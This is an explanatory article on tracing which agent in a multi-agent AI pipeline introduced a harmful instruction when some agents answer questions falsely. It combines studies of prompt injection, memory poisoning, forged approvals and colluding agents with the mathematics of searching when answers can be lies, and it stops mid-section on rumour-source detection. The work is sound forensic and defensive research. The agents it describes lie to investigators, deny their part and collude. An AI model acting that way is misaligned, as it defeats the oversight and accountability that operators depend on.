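# Finding which AI agent introduced a harmful instruction when some agents give false reports

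## The problem and what an investigator can ask

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies, with software that lets the model act in steps. The model plans, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from models that only answer prompts. Organisations can split a job between several agents. One might search for material, another summarise it, a third check the summary, and a fourth send an email or change a database. A pipeline is a set of agents that complete a task by passing messages to one another in a fixed or recorded order. Each of these messages is a handoff.

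Sometimes the last agent in a pipeline does damage, such as deleting records or paying the wrong account, because earlier agents passed it an instruction to do so. An investigator then has to find out where the instruction came from. Complete and trustworthy logs would usually show this, but many systems do not keep them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, describes a scenario in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly produce a wrong payment or record, and fragmented logs make it hard to determine which component caused the error. CISA (2026), the US cyber agency and one of the co-authors, listed "accountability gaps" among the risks when it announced the guidance. When the logs are inadequate, the investigator can still question the agents, but some may answer falsely.

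### How the instruction gets in

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, distinguishes several entry points. An attacker can add the harmful instruction to the user's request. The attacker can also plant it in a web page, document or tool result that an agent will read later (indirect prompt injection). Or the attacker can rewrite one agent's system prompt, the standing text that defines its role, so that the agent works for the attacker from the start. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a defence method, adds shared memory as another entry point. It sorts the source of each harmful state into four classes: a message from another agent, a tool result, a memory entry, or the agent itself.

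The last class does not require an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models cases where an agent makes an error, by stating something incorrect or by citing a log or document that does not support its claim. Later agents take the statement into their context and build on it, and the whole system can settle on a false consensus.

The introducer is the agent at which the harmful instruction first entered the pipeline, whether that agent wrote the instruction or took it from outside material. A relay is an agent that received the instruction from another agent and passed it on or acted on it. The agent that does the damage is often only a relay because of how pipelines are designed. Designers tend to follow good practice and give few permissions to agents that read web pages and incoming mail. They let only agents that take orders from inside the pipeline delete data or make payments. An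 attacker who reaches an agent with few permissions can then act through one with more, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the resulting audit logs can look legitimate because a trusted agent did perform the action.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a small pipeline of this kind and measured how far a compromise spreads. A Supervisor routes each task, a Researcher retrieves material, a Validator reviews it and an Executor acts on a real but sandboxed database of 1,000 email headers. Only the Researcher and the Validator run on a language model. The team ran a test set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times with different random seeds. In an attack they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forges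 an approval. With no further check before the action, all 24 unsafe tasks reached execution in every run. When the team required a signed, single-use token for each task and a separate check against a written policy, no unsafe tasks reached execution, even though the Validator was still compromised. In a follow-up test against an attacker who held the signing key, the token alone stopped no unsafe tasks, and only the policy check blocked them.

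The 100% figure shows only what an Executor does with a forged approval, because the routine that stood in for the Validator forged one every time without consulting a model. It does not show how easily an attack would succeed against a genuine reviewer. Safin and colleagues tested a genuine reviewer in their other attack, planting a document containing a fabricated approval where the Researcher would retrieve it. No unsafe action followed, with or without the extra checks. The Validator rejected the forgeries, but in the undefended runs it also rejected 59.3% of the legitimate tasks. The team notes that its forgery was conspicuous and that a subtler one might work better.

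Other measurements also suggest that harmful content is often lost as it passes between agents. Yan and colleagues found that attacks on undefended chains succeeded 24.7% to 52.0% of the time, depending on the type of attack and task. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports 500 runs in which agents revised one another's answers. In chains of three, the average score for factual inconsistency fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. An investigator, however, deals with cases in which the instruction survived.

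### Who the investigator is looking for

In the memory-poisoning attack, the database records would point to the Executor, but the Validator introduced the harmful instruction. If the planted document had worked, the Researcher would have introduced the instruction, and the Validator could not have traced the forgery to its origin because it saw only a summary that didn't indicate the source.

An agent that gives a false answer did not necessarily introduce the harmful instruction. A Researcher that copied the instruction from a poisoned page may report this accurately, while a relay further down gives a false account of its own part.

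Responsibility is a separate matter, and it falls on people and organisations. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent should have an identifiable party responsible for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In the four-agent pipeline, that party might be the attacker who compromised the Validator or the operator who let the Executor act on an unverified approval. Knowing the introducer helps to decide which of them is responsible, but is not enough on its own. Reid and colleagues also warn that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour arises only from the interaction of several agents. Questioning cannot identify an introducer in such cases because there is none.

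### The three questions

A witness is an agent that answers an investigator's questions about what it sent, received or saw. Its first-hand knowledge is limited because only the sender and the receiver see a handoff, unless the system keeps a record. An investigator can ask three questions that rely on this knowledge.

- The identity question is "did you originate it?" An honest yes ends the search, and an honest no removes one suspect.
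- The direction question is "who sent it to you?" An honest answer names the next agent to ask.
- The arrival question is "was it already in what you received?" In a chain, an honest yes places the introducer somewhere earlier, and an honest no places it at that agent or later.

The identity and direction questions come from research on rumours. *Rumor Source Detection under Querying with Untruthful Answers* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2017) studies an investigator who knows which members of a social network have heard a rumour and who is connected to whom, and who wants to find the person who started it. Questioning people improves the chance of finding the source. Without it, in the regular tree-shaped networks that theorists usually analyse, the best estimate is correct at most 31% of the time once the rumour has spread widely.

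In a pipeline with a known order, the investigator already knows which agent sends to which, so the direction question reduces to the arrival question, which has a yes or no answer. In that question, "what you received" must mean the message from the previous agent. An agent that picked up the instruction from a web page also received it in a loose sense, but its correct answer is no because it introduced the instruction to the pipeline.

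The query budget is the total number of questions the investigator may ask, including repeated questions. Choi and colleagues count each question as one unit. Their later and fuller paper, *Information Source Finding in Networks* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2020), counts an identity question and its follow-up direction question together as one unit, so budgets from the two papers are not directly comparable. The investigator uses the budget to reach a target probability of correct attribution, which is the chance of naming the true introducer. Both papers write this target as 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of a wrong verdict that the investigator will accept. A δ of 0.05 means being right at least 95% of the time.

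### A chain of sixteen honest agents

Take sixteen agents, A1 to A16, each of which passes its output to the next. The harmful instruction is present in what A16 produces. Exactly one agent introduced it, every later agent passed it on, and every witness answers correctly. (Few real systems look like this. Reid and colleagues, after consulting a selection of firms, found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents by design, with coding tools that start their own worker agents as an exception.)

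Suppose A5 introduced the harmful instruction. The investigator does not know this and asks the agent that splits the remaining suspects in half the arrival question.

| Question | Agent asked | Was it already in what you received? | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A9 | Yes | A1 to A8 |
| 2 | A5 | No | A5 to A8 |
| 3 | A7 | Yes | A5 and A6 |
| 4 | A6 | Yes | A5 |

A9 received the instruction from A8, so it must have entered at A8 or earlier. A5 received a clean message from A4, so A1 to A4 are cleared, but A5 could still be the introducer. A7 received the instruction, which leaves A5 and A6. A6 also received it, so the introducer must be A5. If the introducer had been A12, the investigator would also have needed four questions, asking A9, A13, A11 and A12 in that order, and only A13 would have reported receiving the instruction.

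No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can guarantee success with fewer than four questions. Three answers can form only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, too few to tell sixteen suspects apart, whereas four can form sixteen. Searching a chain of *n* honest agents takes log₂ *n* questions, rounded up, so a chain of 1,000 takes ten. An investigator who can't ask enough questions has to guess among the remaining suspects. If all sixteen agents are equally likely suspects at first, a guess without any questions is right one time in sixteen. Each question doubles that chance, so after three it is one in two.

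Other ways of asking take more questions. Asking agents identity questions one after another may take fifteen attempts. Direction questions that start at A16 and work backwards reach A5 on the twelfth. The saving in questions also depends on choosing each witness based on the previous answer, which Choi and colleagues call adaptive querying. An investigator who had to send all the arrival questions at once would need fifteen, to A2 through A16, because only A6's answer can distinguish A5 from A6 as the source, only A7's can distinguish A6 from A7, and so on along the chain.

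The verdict against A5 rests on two neighbouring answers: A6's statement that the instruction had already arrived, and A5's own statement that it had not. The same holds for any introducer between A2 and A15. Unless the introducer is A1, halving ends up questioning the introducer and relying on its answer, which is the answer a dishonest introducer has most reason to falsify. (If A1 is the introducer, A9, A5, A3 and A2 all answer yes, and the investigator names A1 without asking it anything.)

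The example also assumes that the instruction stays recognisable. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) describes a case where it does not. Chains of three commercial models judged whether Taiwanese officials should lose their seats in recall votes, across 32 cases. The first agent was shown ten real social-media comments that mostly favoured recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, its stance moved by 0.171 towards recall, and the third agent's moved by 0.078, a shift 54% smaller. Yet only 4.9% of the first agent's written reasons repeated a claim from the comments. The influence travelled mostly in the free-text reasoning that each agent passed on. If an investigator asked the second agent whether the manipulation was already in the message it received, neither yes nor no would be quite accurate, because the message was slanted but no particular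 sentence contained the manipulation. The study covers one political topic in one language, and a language model scored the repeated claims. Still, it suggests that asking whether the manipulation had already arrived works much better for commands, account numbers and forged approvals than for persuasion.

### How a report can be false

Halving gives the wrong result if even one answer is false. Suppose A5 introduced the instruction and A9, which only relayed it, wrongly answers no, while every other agent answers correctly. The investigator then asks A13, A11 and A10, hears yes from each, and concludes that A9 introduced the instruction. This conclusion is wrong even though the four answers are consistent with each other.

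A false report is an answer that does not match what happened, whether by mistake or on purpose. Mathematicians who study searches with false answers call any such answer a lie, because the cause does not affect the count. In experiments on AI agents, it makes more sense to reserve "lie" for a false report that the agent had the information to avoid. What the investigator can achieve depends on which of the following assumptions holds.

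- Honest mistake: the witness answers wrongly because it lacks or misreads the information. Language models are prone to this, since they tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible text.
- Capped lies: at most a known number of the answers are false, and the investigator does not know which ones.
- Random lies: each answer is false with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Choi and colleagues assume this, along with a bias towards the truth, so that putting the same question to the same witness many times and taking the majority answer gradually filters out the lies.
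- Persistent answers: an agent gives the same answer however often the investigator asks it. Repetition then gains nothing, and any correction has to come from a different witness or from a record.
- Collusion: agents coordinate so that their false reports support one another, and agreement between two witnesses no longer counts as independent confirmation. Kavathekar and colleagues create colluding agents by writing system prompts that direct several of them towards a shared harmful goal. They contrast these with a "Byzantine" agent, which turns out contradictory or nonsensical output and is easier to spot.

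These assumptions can overlap. A colluding agent may also be persistent, and an honest mistake may be as persistent as a deliberate lie if the agent misreads the same stored message each time. A cap on the number of lies also covers collusion, as long as the colluders' false answers stay within the cap, because it applies regardless of which agents lie or why. Random lies exclude collusion because they are assumed to be independent, and colluders coordinate their answers.

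## How many questions are needed when the number of lies is capped

One false answer is enough to lead the halving search to the wrong agent, so an investigator who expects lies has to ask extra questions. Mathematicians have studied for decades how many are needed. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys their results, most of which concern the Rényi–Ulam game, a guessing game named after the two mathematicians who independently proposed it.

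In this game, a Responder thinks of one item from a list that both players know, and a Questioner tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions about whether it is in a given subset of the list. Under the capped-lies assumption, the Responder may lie up to *e* times in the whole game. The problem is to find the smallest number of questions, *q*, that guarantees the right item however the Responder behaves. Stanisław Ulam posed it in his 1976 autobiography for a number between one and a million, with one or two lies. Alfréd Rényi had described a version with random errors in 1961, using practical examples such as finding the faulty part of a machine when the tests are unreliable.

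The closest match in a pipeline is an investigator questioning a single witness that saw every handoff, such as a coordinator that routes all the messages. The list is the sixteen agents, the item is the agent that introduced the harmful instruction, and the investigator can ask the coordinator about any group of agents.

### The counting bound

One defence is to repeat each of the four halving questions until *e* + 1 answers agree, since those answers cannot all be lies. With at most one lie, this takes up to nine questions, two for each halving question plus one more if the lie creates a tie. For a million suspects, it takes up to 41. A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of questions needed, which is well below these figures.

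Suppose a plan of *q* questions always finds the introducer among *n* suspects. Each question may depend on earlier answers.

1. Every run of the plan produces a string of *q* answers, and only 2^q such strings exist.
2. The identity of the introducer, together with the positions of the lies, fixes the whole string.
3. There are C(q, i) ways to choose which *i* of the *q* answers are lies, where C(q, i) = q! / (i! (q − i)!). Allowing anything from zero to *e* lies gives C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, e) ways.
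4. For the same introducer, two different choices of lies give different strings. Up to the point where the choices first differ, the investigator has heard the same answers and so asks the same question. One choice then gives the true answer and the other the false one.
5. Two different introducers must never give the same string, because the investigator could not tell which of them to name.

The plan therefore needs at least this many different strings:

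n × (C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, e)) ≤ 2^q

With sixteen suspects and one lie, the sum in brackets is 1 + *q*. Six questions would need 16 × 7 = 112 strings, but only 64 exist. Seven questions need 16 × 8 = 128, which is exactly how many exist. With two lies, nine questions would need 736 strings, but only 512 exist, while ten need 896 of the 1,024 that exist. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

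| Suspects | No lies | Up to 1 lie | Up to 2 lies | Up to 3 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 25 | 29 | 33 |

The bound rules out shorter plans but does not prove that a plan of the stated length exists. According to the results Pelc collects, one exists for every entry in this table. With one lie, the bound is exact for any even number of suspects. With two lies, it is exact for every power of two except four, where the bound is seven questions but the investigator needs eight. With three lies, it is exact for every power of two except four, eight and thirty-two. Beyond three lies, mathematicians lack an exact formula that covers every number of suspects. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) cites a general guarantee that the true minimum exceeds the bound by at most *e* questions.

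Each additional lie allowed eventually adds about three questions to the minimum. For a million suspects, the first lie adds five questions and the next two add four each. When the cap *e* is nine lies or more, the minimum is 3*e* + 26 questions.

### A plan for one lie

Elwyn Berlekamp, who developed the standard tools for analysing the game, counted for each suspect how many answers would have to be lies if that suspect were the introducer. If the cap is one lie, a suspect is cleared once two answers would have to be lies. In the run below, A5 is again the introducer, and the coordinator lies in its first answer and then tells the truth.

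| Question | Is the introducer one of these? | Answer | Suspects needing no lie | Suspects needing one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 to A8 | No (false) | A9 to A16 | A1 to A8 |
| 2 | A1 to A4, A9 to A12 | No | A13 to A16 | A5 to A12 |
| 3 | A1, A2, A5, A6, A9, A10, A13, A14 | Yes | A13, A14 | A5, A6, A9, A10, A15, A16 |
| 4 | The odd-numbered agents | Yes | A13 | A5, A9, A14, A15 |
| 5 | A13, A14 | No | None | A5, A9, A13, A15 |
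| 6 | A5, A9 | Yes | None | A5, A9 |
| 7 | A5 | Yes | None | A5 |

After four questions, an investigator who trusted the witness would conclude that A13 is guilty. Question 5 tests this by asking about A13 and A14 together. If it asked about A13 alone, a "no" would leave five suspects, too many to separate with the two remaining questions. Including A14 means that a "no" leaves only four, which two questions can separate. Each of those four can be guilty only if the witness has already used its one lie, so the last two answers must be true. If the answer to question 5 had been "yes", only A13 and A14 would have remained, and it would have taken at most two more questions to identify the guilty agent.

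Berlekamp's method gives a systematic way to choose questions. Each suspect gets a weight equal to the number of possible sequences of remaining answers if that suspect were the introducer. With *r* questions left, a suspect consistent with every answer so far has weight *r* + 1, because the witness may tell the truth throughout or lie at any one of *r* points. A suspect inconsistent with one answer has weight 1, because the remaining answers would all have to be true. The investigator picks the question that divides the total weight most evenly between "yes" and "no". In the run above, the total starts at 128 and halves with every answer until it reaches 1.

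### Seven questions fixed in advance

The investigator could also write down all seven questions before hearing any answer and find the agent that introduced the instruction. The method is the Hamming code, which engineers use to correct a bit that flips in transmission.

Questions 1 to 4 stay as they are in the table, and questions 5 to 7 each check a different three of them. Question 5 asks whether the true answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 contain an odd number of yeses. This is the same as asking whether the responsible agent is one of A1, A2, A7, A8 and A11 to A14, since those are the agents with an odd number. Question 6 does the same for questions 1, 2 and 4, and question 7 for questions 1, 3 and 4.

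If every answer is true, all three checks agree with the first four answers. A lie in answer 1 makes all three checks disagree. A lie in answer 2 makes checks 5 and 6 disagree, a lie in answer 3 affects checks 5 and 7, and a lie in answer 4 affects checks 6 and 7. A lie in one of the checks makes only that check disagree. Each of the eight possibilities, including no lie, produces a different pattern, so the investigator can find any lie and reverse it.

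Fixing the questions in advance sometimes means asking more of them. With one lie, the smallest case where this happens is 21 suspects, which takes nine fixed questions but only eight if each question can depend on earlier answers. Pelc reports that a little adaptability removes most of the difference. With two lies and sixteen suspects, the minimum of ten questions can be achieved in two rounds.

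Both seven-question plans depend on the cap being right. Each of the 128 possible strings of answers matches exactly one suspect with at most one lie. If the witness lies twice, its answers therefore always point to an innocent agent, without showing that the witness broke the cap. With the fixed questions, an eighth that checks the other seven together would reveal that there were two lies, but not which answers were false. An investigator who is unsure of the cap should probably ask the extra question.

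### The questions a chain allows

Few pipelines have a witness that saw everything. On a chain, asking A9 the arrival question amounts to asking whether the introducer is among A1 to A8. Every arrival question splits the chain at one point in this way, and mathematicians call such a question a comparison or threshold question. No single arrival question can test whether the introducer is in a group such as "the odd-numbered agents".

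If the investigator can adapt, this restriction adds very few questions. Joel Spencer's formula, which Pelc gives, guarantees success with eight threshold questions for sixteen suspects and one lie. Seven are too few. With seven questions, the starting weight equals the number of possible answer strings, so each question must divide the weight exactly in half. The first cut must therefore fall between A8 and A9. If the answer is "no", the most even second cut is between A11 and A12, which leaves a weight of 31 after a "yes" and 33 after a "no". The five remaining answers can form only 32 strings, too few for a weight of 33. For a million suspects, the restriction adds no questions, and 25 threshold questions still suffice.

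Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, study questions that are more flexible than thresholds but more restricted than arbitrary groups. When the number of suspects is a power of two, questions about one unbroken stretch, such as A5 to A8, are enough to achieve the minimum number of questions for one lie. Two stretches per question are enough for two lies, with a few exceptions, and Cicalese and Rossi show that four are enough for three lies. These questions are less useful on a chain than they seem, because the investigator has to combine the answers of two agents, one at each end, to learn about a single stretch.

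Sending all the threshold questions at once took fifteen questions when every agent was honest. The investigator now has to ask each question 2*e* + 1 times to outvote *e* lies, so one possible lie raises the total to 45.

Identity questions, which ask about one candidate at a time, are also inefficient. Fraknói and colleagues give the minimum number needed as (*e* + 1)*n* − 1. Clearing a suspect takes *e* + 1 denials, because *e* of them might be lies. The investigator has to clear fifteen of the sixteen agents this way, and the lies can waste up to *e* more questions.

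| Questions allowed, 16 suspects | No lies | Up to 1 lie | Up to 2 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group, adapting to the answers | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Thresholds, adapting to the answers | 4 | 8 | 10 to 12 |
| Thresholds, all sent at once | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| One agent at a time | 15 | 31 | 47 |

All these figures assume that the investigator can repeat a question and that the cap still covers whatever lies come back.

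False denials are probably more common than false confessions, because a guilty agent has a reason to deny its part and an innocent one has little reason to confess. Pelc describes a version of the game in which only "no" answers can be false. Knowing this saves just one or two questions when there is one such lie, the investigator can ask about any group, and the number of suspects is a power of two. Sixteen suspects then take five or six questions instead of seven.

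### Capping the share of false answers

Assuming a fixed number of lies is optimistic for a long interrogation, because an agent that lies twice in ten answers may well lie twenty times in a hundred. The cap can instead be a fraction *p* of all the answers, but if *p* is too high, no plan works, however many questions the investigator asks.

When the questions are set in advance, the limit on *p* is 1/4. Below that, a number of questions proportional to log *n* is enough, but above it, search is impossible once the list of suspects is long enough. This is because each suspect has a fixed list of true answers, and across many suspects, two such lists differ on average in at most about half of the places. Some pair therefore differs in about half of the places or fewer. A witness that lies in half of the places where that pair differs, or at most about a quarter of the total, gives answers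 that fit both suspects equally well. For sixteen suspects, the same argument puts the limit at 4/15, or about 27%.

When the investigator can adapt, the limit rises to one third. Below that limit, a number of questions proportional to log *n* is again enough, even if they are all threshold questions. At one third or above, search is impossible with five or more suspects. This fits the earlier finding that each lie adds about three questions. The minimum for sixteen suspects in the first table is 3*e* + 4, so lies make up *e*/(3*e* + 4) of the answers in those plans, which is always less than a third.

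If the investigator sends all the threshold questions at once, a chain of sixteen agents requires 15 × (2*e* + 1) questions to tolerate *e* lies. The method therefore works only if fewer than one answer in thirty is a lie, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the chain grows.

The investigator's task is easier if the cap applies at every stage, so that lies never exceed a fraction *p* of the answers given so far, because the witness can't then save its lies for a crucial stretch. An adaptive plan works for any *p* below one half, again with a number of questions proportional to log *n*. Fixed questions also work up to one half, but above one quarter their number grows as a power of *n*. Ryan Borgstrom and Rao Kosaraju showed that when the ordinary cap allows a share of lies between a third and a half, threshold questions can still narrow the suspects to a small group whose size does not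 grow with *n*, though not always to one.

Fewer questions are needed when the lies are confined to a short run of answers. In *The Interval Liar Game*, Doerr, Lengler and Steurer allow up to *k* lies, all within *k* consecutive answers, as might happen if a disturbance briefly affected the witness. For a million suspects and *k* = 3, their plan needs 28 questions, compared with 33 when the three lies can fall anywhere.

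### One responder, many witnesses

The game caps the number of lies, but someone investigating a pipeline is more likely to assume a cap on the number of *liars*, for example that an attacker controls at most *f* of the sixteen agents. If the investigator asks each agent at most *r* questions, the liars can tell at most *f* × *r* lies in total, so the results above hold with *e* = *f* × *r*, even if the liars collude.

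The value of *r* rises whenever the investigator repeats a question. Suppose A5 introduced the instruction and is the only liar. In a halving search, the investigator asks A9 whether the instruction had already arrived, and A9 truthfully says yes. A5 falsely says yes too. A3 and A4 truthfully say no, so the search wrongly identifies A4. To guard against lies, the investigator asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, but A5 lies all three times and the result is the same. One liar has told three lies in twelve answers. A plan that tolerates three lies needs at least thirteen questions, and if the investigator asks A5 once more, the plan has to tolerate four.

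When false answers are persistent, repeating a question uses up the cap on lies as fast as it adds evidence. On a chain, this can leave two neighbours under suspicion whatever the number of questions. The share of liars in a pipeline is also a poor guide to the share of lies. In the example, A5 is one agent in sixteen but gave a quarter of the answers, because an adaptive search tends to concentrate its questions on the introducer and its neighbours.

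Pelc covers a version in which the Questioner may not repeat a question, which represents a permanent fault that gives the same wrong result each time. When the investigator can ask about any group, seven questions are still enough for sixteen suspects and one lie, because questions about different groups can supply the same information as a repeated question. In a chain, the investigator has no such substitute, because only one arrival question separates any two neighbours.

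Two other lines of research in the survey do have many responders. In fault diagnosis, processors in a computer test one another. Sound processors report correctly, faulty ones may report anything, and the task is to find the faulty ones when their number is capped. This is equivalent to finding the liars in a group by asking its members about each other's honesty. The setup only partly fits agent pipelines, because an honest relay knows what its neighbour sent but usually can't tell whether the neighbour is honest. In the other line, which is closer to the direction question, a searcher moves through a network looking for a hidden object. Each node points towards the object, except for a limited number that point the wrong way. Mathematicians have bounded the number of steps for rings, trees and several other regular networks, but most real pipelines are less regular.

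### Finding a bad node on a wireless path

In 2002 Pelc found it hard to name a practical use of the game in which the lies were intentional, other than in wartime. Kozma and Lazos (2009) described one in *Dealing with Liars*: wireless networks in which data packets reach their destination by hopping from node to node. Some nodes drop packets they should forward, either to save energy or because an attacker controls them, and then falsely report that they forwarded them. The sender has to question the nodes along this chain to find the one dropping packets.

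The procedure starts when the destination reports that too few packets are arriving. The sender then audits a node halfway along the path by asking for a signed summary of the packets it forwarded over a certain period and comparing this with what was sent. If the packets are there, the search moves downstream, and if they are missing, it moves upstream. The audited node remains a suspect in both cases because it may have lied, so the search can only narrow the suspects to two neighbours. With a single bad node, the search takes about log₂ *k* audits on a path of *k* nodes, or four for sixteen, and ends at two neighbours whose reports contradict each other, which means at least one of them is lying.

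Two or more colluding nodes can mislead this search by taking turns dropping packets. In an example by Kozma and Lazos, the first and fourth nodes on a path collude. The fourth drops packets while the sender audits the second node, which truthfully reports nothing wrong. The first then drops packets instead, and the third node truthfully reports that packets are missing. The search ends at the link between the second and third nodes, which are both honest.

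To catch this, the sender finally audits both ends of the link at once, about the same packets. The idea comes from Pelc, who also showed that an investigator who will accept either the answer or proof that the witness lied needs only log₂ *n* + *e* questions, rounded up. If the two nodes agree, the sender knows that something misled the search. Unless the packet loss has since stopped, it concludes that at least two nodes are bad, splits the path at that link, and searches each part separately.

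Their other method checks stretches of the path by comparing the reports of the nodes at both ends, and backtracks whenever the answers conflict with earlier ones. With one bad node on a path of *k* nodes, it takes fewer than 4 log₂ *k* + 2 audits, which is fewer than 18 for sixteen nodes. It never ends at a link between two honest nodes, but several colluding neighbours can stall it indefinitely, so the sender has to stop after trying every way of dividing the stretch.

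Neither method identifies which of the two linked nodes is lying. To find out, the sender routes packets around each node in turn, so that the other gets a new neighbour, and checks where the contradiction reappears. This works only if the new neighbours are honest.

Kozma and Lazos simulated 100 randomly placed nodes, with paths of 5 to 15 nodes. They measured communication by counting the messages that nodes sent, plus half of those they received, because receiving uses less energy. During a search, auditing one node at a time required between one and two orders of magnitude less communication than three schemes that monitor packets continuously. It was also slower, because the delay of the halving search grows with the logarithm of the path length, while schemes that watch every node at once can find the culprit within the length of a single audit. The bad nodes switched between dropping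 and forwarding at random, independently of one another, so the measured savings are weak evidence about colluders. *Defending against Collaborative Packet Drop Attacks on MANETs* shows that colluding nodes can defeat the identification in REAct, the earlier system from which the audits come, by sharing their packet summaries.

The assumptions are also more favourable than an investigator of AI agents can expect. The sender and destination are honest, the sender knows exactly what it sent, and honest nodes always answer correctly. Kozma and Lazos treat the number of possible lies as equal to the number of bad nodes only when the sender audits each node at most once. Most importantly, traffic continues, so each audit concerns new packets and a node that keeps dropping them creates new evidence against itself. A harmful instruction may pass through a pipeline only once, in which case questioning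 A5 again produces another account of the same handoff.

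## How many questions are needed when lies are random

A cap on lies protects an investigator even if false answers come at the worst possible moments. Random lies rarely come at those moments, so the investigator can settle for a plan that usually works. In the random-lies model, each answer is independently true with probability *p*, even when an agent is asked the same question again. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) distinguishes this model from the Rényi–Ulam game and from a model in which repeating a question does not produce a fresh answer.

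When lies are random and *p* is above one half, an investigator can make the risk of a wrong verdict, δ, as low as they like by asking enough questions, though no number of questions guarantees the right verdict. A witness that chooses when to lie, however, can defeat any plan once a third of its answers may be false.

### Repeating each question

In the chain of sixteen agents, with *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the four halving questions find the introducer only if all four answers are true, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. If the investigator instead asks each question 29 times and goes with the majority, each majority is wrong 1.2% of the time, and all four are right 95.4% of the time. This takes 4 × 29 = 116 questions. Asking each question 27 times falls just short of the 95% target.

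Repeating each question a fixed number of times is wasteful, because one answer is often clearly ahead long before the 29th repetition. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a rule that stops earlier, once one answer leads by a set margin. With *p* = 0.7, each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "no" divides them by 7/3. A lead of six gives odds of about 161 to 1. Reaching that lead takes just under 15 questions on average. The whole search therefore takes about 59 questions on average, and its verdict is wrong 2.4% of the time.

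### Noisy binary search

Both of these methods settle one halving question before moving to the next. Noisy binary search instead keeps every agent as a suspect and updates the probability that each is the source after every answer.

1. Give all sixteen suspects the same probability.
2. Ask the arrival question at the point that divides the total probability most evenly.
3. Multiply the probability of each suspect that fits the answer by *p*, and that of each other suspect by 1 − *p*. Then rescale so that the total is 1.
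4. Repeat until one suspect's probability reaches 1 − δ.

In the run below, A5 is the introducer and A7 gives one false answer.

| Question | Agent asked | Already in what you received? | A1 to A6, each | A7 | A8 | A9 to A16, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A9 | Yes | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | A7 | No (false) | 5.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | A8 | Yes | 7.8% | 18.3% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
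| 4 | A7 | Yes | 11.2% | 11.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% |

After the third answer, the most even split is at A7 again, so the search returns to A7, whose first answer was false. A7's second answer cancels its first, and the search moves on to A5.

The cost depends on how much each answer reveals. Binary entropy, H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), measures in bits how unpredictable it is whether an answer will be true. An answer carries at most 1 − H(*p*) bits of information about the introducer. At *p* = 0.7 this is 0.119 bits, and singling out one of sixteen suspects takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Dividing gives the rough scale of the search:

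log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) = 4 / 0.119 ≈ 34 questions

The same calculation gives about 8 questions at *p* = 0.9 and 138 at *p* = 0.6.

This figure leaves out most of the cost of being sure. Gu and Xu prove that, for long lists, the average number of questions needed is close to

(1 − δ) log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((2*p* − 1) log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

The second term is about twice the number of queries needed to settle a single question with error δ. This fits a chain, where identifying the introducer depends on two neighbouring answers, the introducer's "no" and the next agent's "yes". For sixteen suspects the formula gives about 50 questions, though it is exact only in the limit of long lists. Gu and Xu also quote a guarantee for lists of any length, from an algorithm that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974.

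| Questions needed, *p* = 0.7, δ = 0.05 | 16 suspects | 1,000,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed repetition and majority vote | 116 | 900 |
| Repetition until one answer leads clearly (average) | 59 | 399 |
| Noisy binary search, guaranteed average | 80 | 215 |
| Noisy binary search, long-list formula | 50 | 177 |
| Noisy binary search, rough scale | 34 | 168 |

On a chain of sixteen agents, simply repeating each question until one answer leads has a better guarantee than noisy binary search. Noisy binary search is more useful on long chains, where settling every halving question separately takes too many repeats.

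### Guessing the source from a snapshot

An investigator may not know the order in which messages passed through a network. Research on rumours starts from a snapshot of the network that shows who has heard the rumour but not when. The survey *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025) describes some methods that pick the most central member of the group that has heard the rumour, and others that calculate which starting point makes the snapshot most likely.

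Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, showed that the two approaches agree on regular trees, which are networks without loops where everyone has the same number of neighbours, *d*. In their model, a member that has the rumour passes it to each neighbour after a random delay. On a regular tree, every possible order of spreading is equally likely, so the best guess is the member from which the rumour could have spread in the largest number of orders. Shah and Zaman call this number rumor centrality. For *N* infected members, it is

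R(*v*) = *N*! / (the product of *T*(*u*) over all infected members *u*)

where *T*(*u*) is the number of members in the branch that begins at *u* if the rumour started at *v*. For *v* itself, this is *N*.

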